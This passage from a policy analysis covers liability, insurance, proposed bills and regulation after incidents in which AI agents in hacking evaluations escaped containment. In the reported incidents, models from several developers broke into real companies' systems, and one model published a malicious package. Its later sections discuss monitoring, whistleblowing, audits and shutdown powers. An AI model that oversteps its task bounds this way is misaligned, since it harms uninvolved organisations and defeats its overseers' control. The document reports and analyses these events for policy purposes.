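In the example, the developer's expected liability falls $950 million short of the expected loss. Suppose it also has a 10% chance each year of a compensable incident, such as a break-in at another company. A court would have to award $9.5 billion in punitive damages each time to cover the shortfall, because 10% of $9.5 billion is $950 million. The developer would then have reason to buy the precaution. If the precaution halved the risk, a court that scaled its award to the risk would award $4.75 billion, saving the developer an expected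 $475 million in addition to the $25 million it already saved.

Weil thinks courts should consider such an award in a case like Hugging Face's. He accepts that the catastrophic risk in July may have been small, because the agents seem to have been trying only to get the benchmark answers. But he argues that after OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and containment had failed, the agents' narrow goal was the only safeguard left, and developers cannot promise that future agents' goals will be as narrow.

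The idea is clever but has several problems. The right award depends on the chance of catastrophe, which is hard to estimate. If the true chance is 0.01%, the award should be $950 million, and if it is 1%, the award should be $95 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. Experts' estimates differ by more than that, and a jury would have no reliable way to choose between them. The method also needs small incidents to be fairly common. If they had a 1% chance each year instead of 10%, the award would again have to be $95 billion.

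A huge award would also make the disclosure problem worse. A developer that could hide half its incidents would pay only half as much on average. To make up the difference, courts would have to double the award for the incidents that came to light, which would give the developer even more reason to hide them.

State law is another obstacle. In California, a claimant seeking punitive damages must show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and a company normally pays only if a senior person took part in the misconduct or approved it. Neither carelessness nor strict liability is enough by itself. A legislature could change these rules.

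It could not change the limits in the US Constitution. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down a punitive award of 500 times the actual harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. If Hugging Face's losses were $20 million (an invented figure), a $9.5 billion award would be 475 times as large. A nine-to-one ratio would cap the award at $180 million. With a 10% chance of an incident, that award would add $18 million to expected liability, about 2% of the shortfall.

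The Court has sometimes considered harm that could have happened but didn't. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it allowed a $10 million punitive award when the actual damages were $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. This looks like Weil's best precedent. However, the Court said in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that only potential harm to the claimant counts, and that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, a group that would include almost all the victims of an AI catastrophe.

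Weil's full proposal therefore looks very unlikely to survive in current US courts. A legislature could get closer to the same result by charging developers an annual fee based on the risk they create. The fee would avoid the ratio problem and apply even if no incident happened, but officials would still have to estimate the risk.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil's other remedy is compulsory liability insurance, so that victims can collect more than the developer is worth. He thinks the requirement should begin when a company deploys a model internally, or perhaps earlier. Insurance could also make developers more careful if insurers charge less for safer practices. Boiler insurers made factories more careful in the nineteenth century by sending inspectors to the ones they covered. An AI insurer might insist on separate networks for hacking tests, or on outside approval before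 a developer restarts a run. But if insurers can't tell how careful each developer is, they have to charge them all similar prices, and insurance then weakens the incentive to be careful.

The amounts are the main difficulty. To make the $200 million precaution worth buying, the developer in the example would need $350 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion. Expected claims would be $350 million a year, and the precaution would halve them. The premium would be much higher than the expected claims because the insurer would have to keep enormous reserves. Insurers can cover car crashes because crashes happen separately and in fairly predictable numbers, but one flaw in a popular AI model could produce thousands of claims in a week. Weil accepts that some of these risks are too large or too closely linked to insure.

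Insurers were already wary before July. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for policies such as those that protect company directors, ruling out claims arising from almost any use or development of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. But Armilla, a start-up working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling policies in 2025 for losses from AI tools that make mistakes. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a thousandth of the $350 billion in the example.

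The victim's own insurance may be more useful for ordinary incidents. Cyber policies often pay for forensic work and rebuilding machines. An insurer that pays can usually take over the victim's claim against whoever caused the loss, so the insurer could sue a developer even if the victim did not want to.

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover a serious accident, and companies would not build reactors without that coverage. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators bought the $60 million of insurance then available and the government promised another $500 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with a pool that the industry funds.

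The operator of a large US reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its large reactors, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 such reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate people for a larger loss, which leaves the amount to a future Congress. After the most serious accidents, operators also give up the defence that they took reasonable care, so victims get something close to strict liability in exchange for the cap. The Supreme Court upheld that exchange in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

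The kind of accident Congress had in mind when it passed the Act has never happened. The worst US nuclear power accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to roughly $71 million in claims and legal costs, which private insurance covered.

An AI version of the nuclear insurance scheme could work well for moderate harm. Compulsory cover of $1 billion per developer could pay for many incidents like the one at Hugging Face, even if the developer had gone bankrupt. A pool would also give developers a reason to watch one another, since each would pay for the others' accidents. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If six developers promised $10 billion each, the pool would cover 6% of a $1 trillion loss. Developers also train similar models in similar ways, so several might need the money at once.

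Price-Anderson is a poor model for preventing catastrophes. With a $16 billion cap, the developer's expected liability in the example would fall from $50 million to at most $16 million, and the precaution would save it $8 million instead of $25 million. The nuclear industry's safety depends much more on licences and inspections than on fear of lawsuits. If a government agreed to cover AI losses above some limit, it should charge for the promise and require inspections. Taxpayers would probably end up paying for a trillion-dollar disaster even without such an agreement, so the agreement would at least get them fees and inspections beforehand.

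### Bills that would change who pays

Lawmakers could settle some of these questions without waiting for courts. Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York based on the principle that someone should be liable when an AI system does something that would be a tort (a civil wrong) if a person had done it. If a user, or a company that adapted the model, intended the conduct or was negligent, that party is liable. Otherwise the developer is liable, however careful it was.

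This rule is narrower than strict liability for dangerous activities, because the AI must have done something wrongful by human standards. It would not cover an agent that takes a rival's customers by offering a lower price, but it would cover one that breaks into the rival's servers. In Hugging Face's case, OpenAI was both the user and the developer, so it would have had to pay in one role or the other.

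Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) described it as a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the senators that existing tort law could already address part of the problem, but urged them to adopt strict liability for developers. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues put more emphasis on keeping up with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

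The next day, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to block offenders.

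Krishnan describes Hawley as pushing for strict liability, but this bill falls well short of that. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its July models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did so. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable, much as in a negligence case. The bill would change hacking law more, because nobody would have to prove that a person at the company intended the break-in. It could also send executives to prison, as Murphy emphasised, which matters more than damages when a company can't pay for the harm it risks.

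On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Third parties have the weakest position today, because users at least have a contract or a product to complain about. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) also describes the draft as intended for people seeking damages from developers.

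An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, sponsored by the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). Claimants could sue on four grounds: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective condition that is unreasonably dangerous (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025). Strict liability doesn't require carelessness, but the claimant still has to show a defect. The blog objects that the bill's findings appear to rest on chatbot lawsuits that no court had yet decided.

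Unlike the EU directive, the AI LEAD Act might cover a model that never left the company. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who designs a covered product for their own commercial use, and one section of the bill concerns harm to businesses as well as consumers. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer could ask the court to dismiss a claim if the developer was available and solvent. A hospital or bank that deployed the model might therefore have to stay in the case if the developer had run out of money.

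Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included similar claims in a discussion draft of her Trump America AI Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), the draft would cover financial losses and damage to reputation as well as injuries and property damage. That would remove one of Hugging Face's main difficulties under existing law. In some cases of very unreasonable design, claimants would not have to show that a safer alternative existed.

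New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 contains the clearest form of strict liability. Landes quotes its rule in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*: a chatbot provider is liable for a user's injury even if it "exercised all reasonable care". But the rule protects only users, so it would not cover Hugging Face, which was not using OpenAI's agents when they broke in.

| Proposal | Who would pay | What the claimant would have to prove | Latest known stage |
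|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island and New York bills | The developer, if no user or intermediary was at fault | The AI did something that would be a tort for a human | Introduced by July 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | For developers, poor safeguards and reason to know that the agent could hack; for operators, knowing use and reckless damage | Announced October 1, 2026 |
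| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Negligence, a broken warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Negligence, a broken warranty or grounds for strict liability | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbot providers | Use of the chatbot injured a user | Passed one Assembly committee on October 19, 2026 |

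Some lawmakers want to reduce developers' liability. A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would give developers immunity when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, provided the developers publish a model card and key design specifications, according to PYMNTS. It would also stop states from setting their own liability rules for those uses. Granting immunity in exchange for disclosure makes some sense when a trained professional checks the output, but it would make little sense for an agent that acts unsupervised.

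On November 9, the law firm Dickinson Wright still described the Hawley–Murphy bill as a proposal (*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026). On December 1, after Democrats had won majorities in both chambers, Trahan (2026) wrote in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the public wants to know who must take responsibility when an agent harms people without being told to. Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, could veto whatever the new majorities pass.

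## Dividing responsibility among developers, contractors, suppliers and victims

OpenAI trained the models that attacked Hugging Face, built the test environment and ran the test, so it has few others to share the blame with. Responsibility is harder to divide when an outside company runs the tests, as Irregular did in 2026 when models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems. If a developer and its contractor both made mistakes, and perhaps the victim was careless too, a court has to decide what share of the loss each should bear.

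### Three ways to divide a loss

The most intuitive way to divide the loss is by fault. A judge or jury assigns each party a percentage based on how careless it was and how closely its carelessness was connected with the harm. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage, and the victim's compensation is reduced by the victim's percentage.

Joint and several liability uses the same percentages, but the victim can collect all the damages except the victim's own share from any one party at fault. That party can then claim the others' shares from them, which lawyers call contribution.

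The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to prevent the next one. Judges seldom apply this as a rule, but it helps in assessing whether other rules give the right party a reason to prevent harm.

Suppose an agent causes a $10 million loss, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to a contractor and 10% to the victim. If the developer and contractor can both pay, the developer ends up paying $6 million and the contractor $3 million under either form of liability, and the victim absorbs the remaining $1 million. If the contractor can pay nothing, the two forms of liability have very different results.

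| Rule | Developer pays | Victim bears | Who bears the contractor's unpaid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $6 million | $4 million | Victim |
| Joint and several liability | $9 million | $1 million | Developer |
| Unpaid share divided by remaining fault | $8.57 million | $1.43 million | Developer and victim, six to one |
| Any fault by the victim bars its claim | $0 | $10 million | Victim, along with everything else |
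| Whole loss on the developer as cheapest avoider | $10 million | $0 | No separate share; the developer pays everything |
| Whole loss on the contractor as cheapest avoider | $0 | $10 million | Victim, because the contractor owes everything and pays nothing |

As a compromise, the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law for US states, divides the unpaid share between the developer and the victim in proportion to their fault. The developer has six times the victim's fault, so it covers six-sevenths of the unpaid $3 million.

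If a jury found the developer 59% at fault for a $10 million economic loss, the contractor 31% and the victim 10%, the developer would probably owe $9 million in California. Victims there can generally recover economic losses, such as repair bills, under joint and several liability, which lets them collect the full award from any one defendant. In New Jersey the developer would owe only $5.9 million, because a defendant generally has to pay the full award only if it bears at least 60% of the fault. Alabama, whose attorney general is investigating OpenAI, is one of the few states where a victim's own carelessness can still defeat a negligence claim completely.

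Joint and several liability makes the developer in the example pay 50% more than its share of the fault. That is harsh, but somebody has to bear the $3 million. The developer chose the contractor and could have checked its finances and insurance, while the victim probably didn't know the contractor existed.

### The tests at Irregular

Irregular builds simulated computer networks so that developers can measure how well their models hack. The models were supposed to find hidden information inside the simulation. A configuration mistake gave the models access to the internet, and some attacked real systems.

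Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found when it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's July disclosure. One model attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database of real records. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

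Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during a test by Irregular, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had notified it on July 29 of a similar intrusion into a real website.

Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. Google told the companies but confirmed the intrusions publicly only on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it hadn't needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped before doing further damage. That description of the checks is generous, since they didn't keep Gemini out of the three companies' systems.

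Anthropic has published enough to show who did what in its tests.

| Task | Who did it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model and running it without the usual safeguards | Anthropic | This was deliberate, but it left fewer barriers if something else failed |
| Writing the instructions | Anthropic | They stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on where to search |
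| Choosing the fictional target | Irregular | In one test, the name matched a real company |
| Setting up the network | Irregular | Internet access was on |
| Checking the network beforehand | Neither did enough | Both believed it was isolated |
| Watching the runs | Neither did enough | Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards |
| Stopping the runs | Either could have | Neither knew there was a reason to |

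Each of these runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching would have had time to step in. Meta and Google have published much less, and tasks may have been divided differently in their tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose own tests went wrong in July, would deserve a larger share of any blame than Irregular. AISI gave the models internet access on purpose, turned off their filters against dangerous cyber requests, and did not tell them how they could use the open internet. Its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The developers supplied models that had bad tendencies, but AISI made most of the other decisions.

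### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to human error. The company usually checks that its fictional names don't belong to anyone, but missed this little-known website. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. It also says these incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because the logs of any hacking test are full of attacks.

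Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure in November, and said that the fix was "actually very straightforward", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Calling the fix straightforward may reassure customers, but it would hurt Irregular in court, because an easy fix is usually a precaution that the company could easily have taken earlier. The time pressure could help Irregular if developers set the deadlines to suit their release dates, but Irregular doesn't say who set them.

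Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec was critical, telling The Record that monitoring such tests is "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". Irregular also maintains that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario and are "not materially separate incidents", but Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause does not make several events one incident. He is right, and the distinction matters for compensation because each organisation that a model broke into has its own loss and potentially its own claim.

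### Who was at fault, and who could have prevented it?

Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a good attitude for engineers who want to fix everything within their control, but it is not a legal admission that Anthropic was entirely at fault.

At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but its later experiments made the models look worse. Researchers reran Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, from points in the original transcript, adding clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a similar test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Irregular had no part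 in training any of these models, so the results increase Anthropic's share of the fault.

But Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if Irregular's environments had been isolated as intended. The Mythos 5 break-in needed both an open network and a reckless model, so each party's contribution was necessary for the whole loss. A 60–30 split would therefore measure blame rather than how much of the damage each party caused. This is a large part of the argument for letting a victim recover the full loss from either party.

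Irregular seems to have been the party that could have prevented the network mistake with the least effort. By checking its own environment before the runs, it could have protected outsiders from all four developers' models, whereas each developer would have had to arrange its own check. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called such checks "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Only the developers could have made the models less reckless, though that would have taken much more effort.

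Making Irregular pay the whole loss would work for small incidents. The company has raised $80 million, which could cover a $10 million judgment if it hasn't spent the money, but not a $500 million one.

Other developers' failures should not reduce anyone's share of responsibility. OpenAI told NPR that other laboratories face the same challenge, but Anthropic's and Meta's mistakes did not contribute to the damage at Hugging Face, so a court could not hold those companies responsible for part of it.

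### Suppliers and cloud hosts

California is suing two OpenAI entities and "Does 1-100", according to the state Attorney General's complaint. The Does are placeholders that let a claimant add defendants once it learns who they are. Suppliers are an obvious group to consider.

The July agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's package software, which OpenAI reported to the company. An unknown flaw doesn't prove carelessness, since even careful programmers make mistakes. OpenAI also chose to rely on JFrog's package management tool in an environment for testing hacking agents. JFrog's share of the fault would probably be small or zero. A supplier should bear a much larger share if it had known about a flaw for months without warning customers, or had advertised its product as a secure barrier against hostile code.

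A cloud host usually knows even less about what its customers are doing, and constantly inspecting their files would seriously invade their privacy. It makes more sense to judge hosts by how they respond to warnings. EU law takes roughly this approach to stored content, protecting hosts that are unaware of illegal activity as long as they act quickly once they learn of it. The public registry that received Mythos 5's malicious package did better than that, because its automated systems removed the package after about an hour.

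### Customers who deploy or modify a model

A company that deploys an agent decides what the agent can access. If a hospital gives a scheduling agent permission to delete patient records, and the agent deletes them, the hospital could have prevented the loss by changing one setting. The developer is better placed to know whether the agent tends to ignore instructions. If the developer knew of such a tendency and didn't tell the hospital, it should bear much of the loss. In advice to organisations that deploy agents, the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler said the July disclosures show the risk is "no longer hypothetical". Deployers will therefore also find it harder to claim that such a failure was unforeseeable.

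Responsibility should shift further toward the customer if the customer changes the model. A bank might retrain a model on the bank's own data and accidentally weaken the model's refusals. The bank could test for this before using the model, while the developer might never see the new version. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. The developer could still be liable for a defect that was there from the start.

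### Victims with weak security

Irregular wrote that the website in its best-known incident lacked several common security practices. Gemini got into one company's system by guessing a password, and into two others with credentials it found in public online records. These security lapses could reduce what a victim recovers, but they do not excuse whoever deployed the agent, and the victim still has a claim.

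The California complaint argues that outsiders should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. That goes slightly too far, because anyone who runs a website already needs protection against ordinary criminals. A fair standard would count a guessable password against the victim, but not a failure to withstand a new kind of attack from hundreds of coordinated agents.

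Courts should also ask who exposed the credential. In July, agents found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. The users who published them may have been careless, but that alone shouldn't reduce Hugging Face's compensation. Hugging Face's share of responsibility should depend on its own conduct, such as whether it looked for exposed credentials and limited what each one could give access to.

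### What contracts can settle

A developer and its tester can settle much of the division of responsibility by contract before anything goes wrong. An indemnity commits one party to cover another's losses. Audit rights let one side inspect the other's systems and records. A duty to cooperate can require both to preserve transcripts, identify victims and answer investigators' questions.

Anthropic's tests at Irregular failed partly because the two companies had not confirmed that they understood the network the same way. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup with its customers and wants everyone to agree in advance on rules for sharing transcripts. OpenAI is reviewing how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring, conditions for stopping, and notification.

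Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contains the most specific terms. Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep them off the internet by default and verify this before each evaluation. Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable, since an agent with an impossible task may look for a solution elsewhere. The instructions should tell the agent what it must not do instead of making claims about its surroundings that may be false. If an agent goes out of bounds, the monitor should end the run and alert a person.

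Contracts are less useful for dividing a loss that falls on an outsider. Suppose the contractor in the $10 million example had promised to cover everything the developer had to pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim could still collect $9 million from the developer. The promise would increase the developer's claim against the contractor from $3 million to $9 million, but even the larger claim is worthless if the contractor has no money. A contract that limited the contractor's liability to its $500,000 fee wouldn't bind the victim either, because the victim never agreed to it.

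A testing contract between two companies cannot take away an outsider's rights, but it can usually add to them. It could promise any affected outsider prompt notice and payment of its basic clean-up costs, and state that the outsider can enforce this promise. Victims would then get more than reporters did in August, when Irregular would not tell The Record whether the same flaw had affected any other clients.

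### Should the developer pay first?

The developer trains the model, decides when to remove its safeguards, chooses the tester and profits from the finished product. It usually has the most money and may be the only party that can trace an attack. If it has to compensate the victim first and recover part of the money from the other responsible parties later, the victim needs to find and sue only one company.

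Existing law sometimes produces this result. US courts generally don't hold a company liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but they make exceptions for work that is especially dangerous without special precautions. It seems plausible that letting a model practise hacking with its safeguards off would count as such work. Rylands, the mill owner, likewise had to pay for his contractors' mistake.

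The main argument for spreading responsibility is that a tester who bears none of the loss has less reason to be careful. Suppose a network check costs a tester $20,000 and removes a 1% chance of a $10 million loss. If the tester is liable for 30% of the loss, the check saves the tester $30,000 on average and is worth buying. If the contract caps the tester's liability at $1 million, the check saves only $10,000, so the tester would rather take the risk. A developer that agrees to such a cap should therefore insist on the check and inspect the results.

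Unlimited liability, by contrast, might drive small independent testers out of the market. Under joint and several liability, the victim could demand the whole $9 million from a small tester, which might go bankrupt before it recovered the developer's share. Large developers could also use their bargaining power to demand indemnities that only big testing companies can afford. If small testers left, developers would do more of the testing themselves. That would be a serious loss, because outside testers can find problems that a developer has missed or would rather not publicise.

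When a developer commissions a test, the best arrangement is to let victims collect from the developer first. The developer could then recover from the tester according to fault, up to a limit that the tester can insure, with no limit for deliberate or reckless conduct. Government testers such as AISI need a separate rule because they choose their own tests and are backed by public money.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, also need different treatment. Their developers can't monitor or shut down every copy, and making them pay first for everything users do could end most releases, including models as useful as the one Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack. An open-weight developer should have the same responsibility as any other developer for its tests before release. After release, whoever modifies or runs the model should normally pay first, and the developer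 should pay for its carelessness, such as releasing a model it knew would attack unprompted against outsiders. Many victims would still recover nothing, because the person running the model may be anonymous or have no money.

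## Duties and powers set by public law

A victim gains little by suing an anonymous user of a downloaded model, or a company that cannot pay for the damage, but legislators can set rules that apply before anyone is hurt. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that regulation works better when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for or would probably escape a lawsuit, and that liability works better when the company knows much more than a regulator about its risks and the cost of reducing them. Frontier developers fit both descriptions, so most of the laws passed so far make a developer write its own safety rules and then hold it to them.

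### What a rule can do that damages cannot

In the two weeks before the July break-in, OpenAI's staff dealt with two alerts about its agents. Hugging Face didn't know about the alerts and had no reason to think it had a claim. Even if no one had yet suffered a loss, a regulator with a right to hear about the alerts could have asked what OpenAI's other teams had seen, an outside inspector could have read the logs, and an official with the power to stop the tests could have refused to let them restart on July 7.

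A fine works only if it is large enough. In the earlier example, a developer could halve the risk of a $1 trillion disaster by spending $200 million, but this would save it only $25 million in expected damages. A legislature would have to threaten a fine of at least $175 million to make the spending worthwhile for the developer, or $350 million if inspectors caught only half the violations. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be enough for a company with turnover above about $5.8 billion, if inspectors caught every violation. A power to stop the activity avoids this problem, because the company can't pay a fine and carry on.

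### The state laws and the EU AI Act

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has been in force since the start of 2026. New York's RAISE Act copies much of it. Both apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put their main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
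| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; regulators can add others |
| Internal use | The safety plan must cover it | The safety plan must cover it | Largely outside the Act if the model never reaches the market |
| Safety plan | The developer must publish it and follow it | The developer must publish it and follow it | Code signatories write one and send it to the AI Office |
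| Outside checks | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | The Code generally expects them before release, with exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for safety staff | The state's general labour law | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
| Power to stop a model | None in the Act | None in the Act | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

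Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that lawmakers should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

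California's SB 53 already covered internal use of models when the break-in happened in July. It requires large developers to explain in a plan how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. But each developer writes its own plan, and officials cannot demand a better one merely because they would have chosen stricter limits. OpenAI's governance framework applies its main assessment process to internal models only "in some cases". A developer that commits to little in its plan can follow it fully and still take large risks.

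EU regulators can demand documents, evaluate a model themselves and order a company to reduce a systemic risk, but these powers mostly concern models that companies offer in Europe. The regulators could have asked about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, but would have struggled to use these powers on the research model that did most of the damage. A law that combined California's coverage of internal models with the Commission's powers would have been more useful in July than either existing law was.

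### When the law protects an employee who speaks up

SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. Employees need only reasonable grounds for their belief, and can sue if the company retaliates. The California Governor's Office (2025) says the law protects people who disclose "significant health and safety risks".

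An employee who saw the agents' messages in May might still have fallen outside this rule. Most people would have taken a few agents leaving each other notes for a strange bug, not a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. The warnings a company most needs to hear early are often too minor or uncertain for either law to cover.

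Legal protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, a private evaluator. SB 53 protects disclosures to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to private evaluators. If legislators want outside evaluators to learn what staff know, they should also protect disclosures to those evaluators, at least when the company has hired them.

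Large developers must also give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and show the reports to directors and officers each quarter. A report filed in late May might therefore not have reached the board until after the July break-in. A shorter deadline for warnings about agents that are still running would fix this with little extra work.

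### Who may audit a developer

In September, Newsom signed two laws meant to create a supply of trustworthy auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

California's AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register with the state from January 1, 2029. An auditor may not review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company within the past 12 months. Audit reports must list the deficiencies found and how to fix them, and auditors must keep the reports for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

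The other law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organisations". They may charge market rates, but their pay cannot depend on what they find, and they must reach their conclusions free of the audited company's control. However, nobody has to hire one to develop or run an AI system in California, according to the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

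METR's July inquiry suggests how hard the independence test will be to apply. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* connects the law with the roughly $400,000 of free computing credits that OpenAI gave METR. The credits might pass the rule on payment because they were not a reward for a favourable finding. OpenAI's control over the inquiry's scope, records and published quotations is a more serious problem. An approved auditor would need contractual rights to records and publication, because a rule about its own integrity doesn't grant those rights.

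Companies have some reason to buy an audit voluntarily. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, a properly conducted audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat it as a mitigating factor. But an audit could also hurt a developer that ignored a flaw it reported, because the report would be strong evidence of carelessness. A careful company would therefore benefit from an audit, while a careless one could avoid creating such evidence by not ordering one.

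Newsom issued an executive order to strengthen the system on September 18, nine days after signing the laws. It brought forward several deadlines, so the state must publish its criteria for approved auditors by May 2027. It also asked experts to consider requiring auditors inside frontier laboratories, independent checks of safety plans, and an emergency shutdown for frontier models, with regular tests by an outside organisation. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), another proposal would add "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack" to the incidents that developers must report. That suggests the governor's office also doubts whether SB 53 covered the attack. The recommendations were due by November 16, and most would need new legislation.

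### Federal proposals to stop a model

No federal law gives an agency a specific power to halt a dangerous frontier model. Several proposals would create that power, and they differ mainly in how serious the danger must appear before the government can act.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on the most advanced developers. Companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, notes that the negotiators had not published any text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

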